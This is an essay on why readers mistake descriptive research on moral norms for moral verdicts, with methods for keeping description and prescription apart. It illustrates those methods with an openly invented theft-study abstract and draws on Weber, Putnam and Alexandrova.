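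The habit of treating what is common as right is the most relevant one when readers see a plain report that nearly all societies condemn incest. Such a report contains no claims about genes, so readers have little reason to think of incest or its condemnation as natural, and it contains no blame. The experiments on common behaviour suggest that some readers will take the near-universal condemnation as a sign that incest is wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments mostly varied how many people did something rather than how many disapproved of it.

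The closest evidence comes from another part of the study of Ben. Some participants also read that persuading the sect would go against its religion, and that under the code of Ben's professional association, members should respect the beliefs of the people they study. These participants thought persuasion less morally right, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment. The added text reported these rules without saying they were correct. However, readers may think that Ben, as an anthropologist, has agreed to follow his profession's code, whereas someone reading a survey of 60 societies has not agreed to follow those societies' rules.

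A single article may also contain facts that lead readers to opposite moral conclusions. Broude and Greene, for example, found that many societies condemned extramarital sex, but that it was common among men in most of the societies for which they had information on men's behaviour. A reader who treats what is common as right could take the condemnation as evidence that adultery is wrong, or the men's behaviour as evidence that it is right. Her choice may depend on what she already thinks.

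### Readers' own opinions and the effect of warnings

In *Drawing Moral Inferences from Descriptive Science*, Friedrich, Kierniesky and Cardon (1989) asked students to read summaries of social science research and say whether various statements about it were true. Some of the statements were moral conclusions that the findings did not establish. Students often accepted these conclusions, especially if the findings fitted views they already held. When they took the test again seven weeks later, their own views influenced their answers more than before.

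Memory may be part of the reason. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people tend to confuse what is common with what is moral when they recall what they have read. A reader may understand that a survey reports what people condemn, but weeks later misremember it as a scientific finding that those things are wrong. A comprehension test straight after reading would miss this mistake.

A later experiment tested whether warning readers against drawing moral conclusions from research stops them from doing so. In it, 116 people read two essays in the style of news reports, one about how sugary food advertisements influence children and one about the psychological needs and motives to which conservative beliefs appeal. Some versions only summarised the research, some included the warning, and some argued for a moral conclusion. At first, readers who had seen the warning made fewer unsupported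 moral inferences than those who had read the plain summary. Two weeks later, this difference had disappeared for both essays. It made no difference whether the warning came at the beginning or the end.

With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting benefit. But it did detect a rise in mistakes among people who had seen the warning, which is hard to explain if the warning had worked well for the whole two weeks. Participants also tended to think that the writer and the researchers shared their own moral views, so two readers who disagree about an issue may each believe that the same neutral article supports their view.

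Readers have to remember a warning separately from the finding. An explanation of how a norm arose might work better because it changes how they understand the norm, as in the experiment about brides and the queen. That experiment measured children's opinions immediately, though, so its effect may fade too. A lesson on the difference between "is" and "ought", with examples to practise on, might last longer than a sentence in an article, but none of these experiments tested one.

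## Methods for keeping description and prescription apart

A warning against drawing moral conclusions seems to stop working within two weeks. Researchers who don't want readers to mistake a finding for a verdict therefore need to write the finding itself more carefully. Six safeguards can help, and this invented abstract needs all of them:

> **Why stealing is wrong everywhere**
>
> Every society knows that theft is wrong. We read ethnographies of 40 societies and found that this moral truth is universal. It evolved because respect for property prevents fights. Theft is therefore maladaptive, and governments should protect property more firmly.

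Suppose ethnographies of 34 societies describe how people judged someone who took goods from a member of their own community without permission. People condemned this in 33 societies and admired it in one. For 20 of these societies, the ethnographies also describe how people judged taking goods from outsiders. People condemned it in 8 and admired it in 12. The abstract includes none of these numbers.

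### Naming the people who judge

A researcher can rewrite each moral sentence to name the society and the people whose judgement it reports, then check that it still makes sense with "regarded as" written out. "Theft is wrong" becomes "Most people in these 33 societies regarded theft as wrong." The abstract's first sentence fails this check because it uses "knows", where "believes" would leave open whether theft is wrong. People can only know what is true, so anyone who writes that every society knows theft is wrong is also claiming that it is wrong.

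Keeping description and prescription apart prevents an argument from relying on a change in the meaning of "wrong". In a 1917 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that someone studying a norm is concerned with its "existence" and not its "validity". He gave the example of a statistician who counts mistakes in other people's arithmetic and relies on the multiplication table for her own calculations. If those people use a different method, she may have to count how often they apply it correctly by their own standards, even if she thinks the method is faulty.

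Weber also advised social scientists to give up the word "adaptation", because writers used it both to explain a group's moral views and to praise those views as appropriate. He noted that birth statistics showed the richest classes to be the worst adapted in the biological sense. The word "maladaptive" in the paper's abstract is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers did not measure how many children people had, so they should delete the claim.

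Sentences that say who condemns an act are longer and clumsier, and they require information that the sources may lack. An ethnographer who wrote that "the people" despise thieves may have talked mainly to men who owned cattle. A researcher using that account then has to admit that she doesn't know what everyone else thought.

Writing out "regarded as" doesn't help when the judgement is part of a word's meaning. "Theft" usually means taking something wrongfully. People who are proud of raiding their neighbours' herds are unlikely to call it theft, so "people everywhere regard theft as wrong" may be true simply because of what "theft" means. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the act, for example as "taking goods from another person without permission".

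### Fixing the rules before reading

Before reading any ethnographies, researchers can write down what counts as a moral norm and what counts as condemning an act. This stops them from adjusting their definition of morality to suit the results. They can then give passages from the ethnographies to coders who don't know the hypothesis and so are less likely to read a universal norm into ambiguous passages.

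Evidence from biology suggests that blinding matters. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) found that studies in the life sciences rarely used blind methods, and that studies without them tended to report larger effects. Kardish and colleagues (2015) cite a survey of research on whether ants recognise their kin, where 71 per cent of studies did not report blind observation. They also cite a comparison of methods for estimating how much of woody plants animals had eaten, where unblinded estimates were nearly 500 per cent higher. Studies without blinding may be weaker in other ways too, so blinding may not account for the whole difference. Fixed rules matter even when nobody is hoping for a particular result. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports that effect sizes varied with the decisions analysts made about the same data.

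Blind coders also need to see all the material. Curry and colleagues' blind coder saw only the paragraphs that two of the authors had already judged relevant, and so could not have caught a passage condemning bravery if the authors had overlooked it.

Independent coders take time and money, and a definition fixed in advance may be a poor one. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of supernatural punishment in 15 cultures, criticises databases of coded ethnographies for using outdated schemes. One such scheme requires a god who enforces morality to be a creator as well, so it would miss a local spirit that punishes thieves but did not make the world.

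A coding scheme may also lack a category that turns out to matter. Curry and colleagues had no code for indifference to a cooperative behaviour. When a reviewer asked about this, they replied that there were no such cases and that they would certainly have noticed any. The theft study should have a code for indifference from the start, so that readers don't have to rely on the researchers' memory.

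Nor can any number of independent coders remove a value judgement from the definition they apply.

### Separating the report from its explanation

Researchers can say what evidence would refute their report and, separately, what would refute their explanation. The report that people in 33 societies condemned taking goods from a community member would be wrong if the ethnographers had misunderstood the people they studied. The explanation is that selection favoured this condemnation because it prevents fights. If that is right, people should object more to someone who takes a thing its holder would fight to keep than to someone who takes something of little value. If they object equally to both, that would count against the explanation but not the report.

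Readers are then less likely to accept a speculative explanation just because it comes with a well-supported report. Stating what would refute each claim also exposes moral claims that look like findings. A passage in an ethnography could show that fewer societies condemn theft than the researchers thought, but not that theft is permissible, so "this moral truth" cannot be one of the study's findings.

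There may be no evidence that could refute claims about the distant past, such as the claims Hufendiek questions about when authority became a norm. Authors who commit themselves in advance also can no longer explain away exceptions later, which restricts them but helps readers.

### Writing out the moral premise

If researchers want to draw a moral conclusion, they can list the moral premise beside the factual ones and defend it. The abstract's recommendation would need an argument like this:

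1. Governments ought to prevent violence between citizens.
2. Firmer protection of property would prevent violence.
3. So governments ought to protect property more firmly.

Line 1 is a moral premise that most people would accept, though it doesn't settle whether preventing a few fights justifies jailing people who steal food. Line 2 is factual, but the study has no evidence for it, because it recorded what people condemned and not the effects of enforcing the rules. The researchers should drop the recommendation or find that evidence.

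Weber applied the same method to the economist Liefmann, who had argued that producers act in an "economically correct" way when they destroy goods because the price has fallen below cost. Weber showed that this judgement assumed, among other things, that people should always care about interests that continue after their death. It also ignored that some classes might be unable to buy what they needed. Someone could defend these assumptions, but not by economic analysis alone.

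Writing out premises also helps with arguments from function. Someone might argue that respect for property exists to prevent fights, so a code that protects property better is a better code. The conclusion follows only if preventing fights matters more than who owns what, a premise that a landless labourer might reject.

Defending a moral premise properly takes space, and an anthropologist may have no training in doing so. Authors can list only the premises they notice. When a moral premise appears beside well-tested facts, some readers may assume the research supports it too.

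### Trying the inference on other practices

The abstract moves from "nearly every society condemns this" to "this is wrong". An author can test that step on a practice that many societies condemn but she thinks is innocent, such as leaving one's parents' religion. She can also test the step from "approved" to "right" on a practice she thinks is wrong. In data that Curry and colleagues cite on 168 societies, people considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate in 90 and a moral duty in 38. If she doesn't conclude that blood-feud killings are right wherever people approve of them, she shouldn't conclude that theft is wrong just because people condemn it.

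In the theft study, the researchers have a suitable case in their own data. People in 12 of 20 societies admired taking goods from outsiders, so the same reasoning would make raids on outsiders right in those societies. Noticing this should also make the researchers wonder why they left the result out. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber said that a useful teacher's main task is to teach students to recognise "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts awkward for their own party's opinions.

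The test also works on other kinds of argument. Someone who defends a norm because it helped groups cooperate can ask whether slave raids did too, and someone who rejects a belief because it evolved can ask whether the belief that pain is bad also evolved.

This test takes only a few minutes, but it depends on the author's own moral judgement. In a society where everyone accepted slavery, no author would have chosen it as an example of an approved practice that is wrong. A consistent relativist could also accept every result of the test, including that a blood feud is right wherever people approve of it.

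### Saying what does not follow

To discourage readers from adding a moral conclusion, the abstract and the press release can each include a sentence such as "The study shows what people condemn, and does not show whether they are right." The title has to be accurate too, because many people who see it never read the abstract. The abstract by Curry and colleagues is clearly about what people consider good, but their title is ambiguous.

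Such a disclaimer is easy to add, but readers soon forget it and journalists may cut it. It also can't correct a biased choice of facts. Weber thought the worst abuse in a lecture hall was to promote one's preferences while seeming to exclude them, by "letting the facts speak for themselves". The theft researchers would be doing this if they reported the 33 societies and left out the 12, even with a disclaimer.

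### The abstract after the changes

> **How people judge taking others' goods in 34 societies**
>
> We studied ethnographies of 40 societies, using coding rules fixed in advance and coders who did not know our hypothesis. For 34 of these societies, the ethnographers describe how people judged someone who took goods from a member of their own community without permission. They report that people condemned this in 33 societies and admired it in one. For 20 societies, they also describe taking goods from outsiders, which people condemned in 8 and admired in 12. We suggest that natural selection favoured condemnation within communities because it prevents fights. If so, we would expect people to object more to the taking of valued goods than of trifles, but we have not tested this. These results do not show whether theft is wrong or how governments should treat it.

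The new version is about three times as long and makes a less exciting headline, but it is more informative because it adds that people often admired taking goods from outsiders.

### Weber's case for keeping evaluations out

Weber asked researchers to keep the facts, including facts about what people value, "unconditionally separate" from their own evaluation of those facts. A related aim, which philosophers call the value-free ideal, is that moral and political values should not influence whether scientists accept a hypothesis.

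Weber insisted that a teacher who evaluates should make clear, to the students and to himself, which of his statements are evaluations. This demand was narrower than critics often suppose. He accepted that values guide the choice of what to study, and he thought discussions of values could be very useful. He preferred teachers to keep their evaluations out of lectures, but conceded that this preference was itself an evaluation and that science could not prove it right.

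Weber wanted scholars to keep personal value judgements out of their work partly because he thought such judgements prevent a full understanding of the facts. In *Science as a Vocation*, he offered to prove this from historians' own works. An art historian who dislikes a style, for example, may call it a decline and fail to see that the artists were pursuing a different ideal.

This is too strong as a general rule, as another of Weber's examples shows. A jurist had said that no anarchist should teach law, because anarchists deny that law is valid. Weber replied that an anarchist could be a good legal scholar and might notice problems in assumptions that other lawyers take for granted. If so, strong values sometimes help a researcher see facts. For example, someone who thinks all property should be held in common might be the first to ask who counted as an owner in those 34 societies.

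His other reason was that students had to attend lectures and could not contradict the professor, who had no special qualification as a moral "prophet". A university press release raises a similar problem, because readers trust it for its research, which gives them no reason to trust the researchers' moral opinions.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Putnam (2004) argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that facts and values are too entangled to be divided absolutely. His main example is the word "cruel". A parent who calls her child's teacher very cruel is criticising him, but a historian can use the same word to report that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once.

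Putnam argues against splitting "cruel" into a description, "causes deep suffering", and a separate judgement that this is wrong, as a defender of the division might try to do. He points out that surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics but were not normally cruel. He also argues that a man who corrupts a young person to stop her from developing a great talent may be very cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Putnam concludes that people can use the word well only if they can take up, at least in imagination, the moral point of view behind it.

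The same is true of "brave", which Socrates distinguished from merely rash. If coders surveying whether people everywhere admire bravery count a risk as brave only when people admired it, they can never find a society that condemns bravery. They could instead record what someone did, such as charging an enemy alone or climbing a cliff for a bet, and then record how others judged it. The survey would then discover which risks people admire, though it would leave out some of what they meant when they called someone brave.

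Putnam's argument doesn't refute Weber's central demand, because someone can take up a point of view in imagination without agreeing with it. Weber said that art historians must be able to evaluate works to understand them, but he still held that the histories they write need not evaluate the works. An ethnographer can likewise learn and accurately report what a village elder would call shameful without finding it shameful.

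Putnam is right that a historian who calls a king cruel in her own voice has judged him. She can avoid this by attributing the judgement to the king's subjects or by describing what he did to them. If she keeps the word as her own, she should accept that she is evaluating him and be ready to defend that judgement.

Putnam also points out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories. Science is therefore not free of all values, but a preference for simple theories can't establish whether theft is wrong.

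His practical worry is that people use the division as a "discussion-stopper", dismissing a moral claim as a mere value judgement to avoid thinking about it. Some do, but a researcher who writes out a moral premise and defends it gives critics something to discuss.

### Disclosing values and testing rival definitions

Alexandrova thinks that scientists should keep some claims whose definitions contain value judgements, provided they handle those judgements openly. She is worried about two dangers. Researchers may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they are relying on values at all. A British Treasury economist, for instance, told a civil servant that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means". To guard against these dangers, she proposes three procedures:

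- **State the values.** Researchers say what value judgements their definitions and measures rely on, and acknowledge that others are possible.
- **Check rival definitions.** They find out whether the result holds whichever definition one prefers.
- **Consult the people concerned.** If the result depends on the definition, those whom the research affects help to choose one.

Stating the values may take only a sentence in a paper's methods section. Hufendiek asks for more from writers on the evolution of morality, who tell complicated stories based on incomplete evidence. She wants them to explain how their values, as well as their evidence, differ from those behind rival accounts.

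The second procedure can show that a claim is too simple. Alexandrova cites research in which higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on which of the two is measured. Similarly, in the theft study, the claim "people condemn theft" is well supported if theft means taking goods from members of one's own community, but not if it includes taking them from outsiders.

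Hufendiek thinks that avoiding harm and being fair are moral matters under most theories, but that the theories differ on how to rank them and on whether authority and purity belong too. If the definition of morality changes, a finding about the condemnation of violence is therefore more likely to still count as a finding about morality than one about the condemnation of disobedience.

Alexandrova's example of consultation is Britain's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 how to measure national well-being. The final measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with facts such as life expectancy. She suggests going further by bringing together scholars, researchers, policymakers and people affected by the research to discuss the options. She admits that such meetings would be expensive and might not succeed. Still, *Can the science of well-being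 be value free?*, a post about her book, bases the legitimacy of this science on openness and inclusion rather than on finding the right theory of well-being.

Consultation is harder to apply to the evolution of morality. Hufendiek doubts that histories of how morality evolved have specific stakeholders, since they concern every human being equally. The stakeholders in a report on a living society are the people it describes, who might point out that an ethnographer mistook the opinion of a few cattle owners for everyone's. But they could not settle by discussion when morality began.

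Historians also have less need than governments to agree on a definition. A government that wants to track national well-being must choose a measure, but a historian can give one date for the origin of parental care and another for the first rules that people discussed. Alexandrova objects that nobody can report results for every possible definition, so choosing which to include takes a value judgement. That is true, but leaving out a definition does not imply that it is wrong, and someone who prefers it can add the missing date.

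### Whether open values invite advocacy

Researchers who are allowed to state their values might take this as permission to promote them with the authority of science. To limit this, Alexandrova proposes that values may influence the choice of definitions, methods and standards of evidence, but after that should play no further part in whether researchers accept a hypothesis. Someone who cares about property rights may choose to study theft for that reason, but may not dismiss the one society that admired it because the result is unwelcome.

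Alexandrova also argues that scientists learn about values by studying facts, and should use what they learn. For example, psychologists who know how institutions affect orphans have good reason to think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being. This is convincing because almost everyone agrees the orphans are worse off. But a researcher who knows what 34 societies condemn is no better able than anyone else to say whether a starving man may steal bread.

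Hufendiek would like writers on the evolution of morality to use such knowledge too. She suggests that we could use Tomasello's research to identify which abilities to strengthen in young children if we want them to learn how to live in egalitarian societies. This advice is useful to people who have that goal. If a writer leaves out the condition, the advice becomes an argument for equality, which needs a moral premise that research on how cooperation evolved does not supply.

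Among lecturers who mixed facts with evaluations, Weber found the most passionate the easiest to tolerate, because their bias was obvious and students could allow for it. He thought students were bound to be confused when a lecturer presented facts and moral appeals in the same calm tone.

But Weber also saw that openness about values is not enough if only one side can speak. His colleague Gustav Schmoller defended the right of professors to express their values, but wanted to exclude Marxists and extreme free traders from university posts. Weber answered that if professors may argue for their values in lectures, every party should be allowed to. Hufendiek finds that egalitarian beliefs are prominent in current research on the evolution of morality. If all the researchers in a field admit to the same values, readers learn where they stand, but the researchers still have little reason to question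 their shared definitions. Critics with other values and checks against rival definitions are more likely to reveal mistakes.
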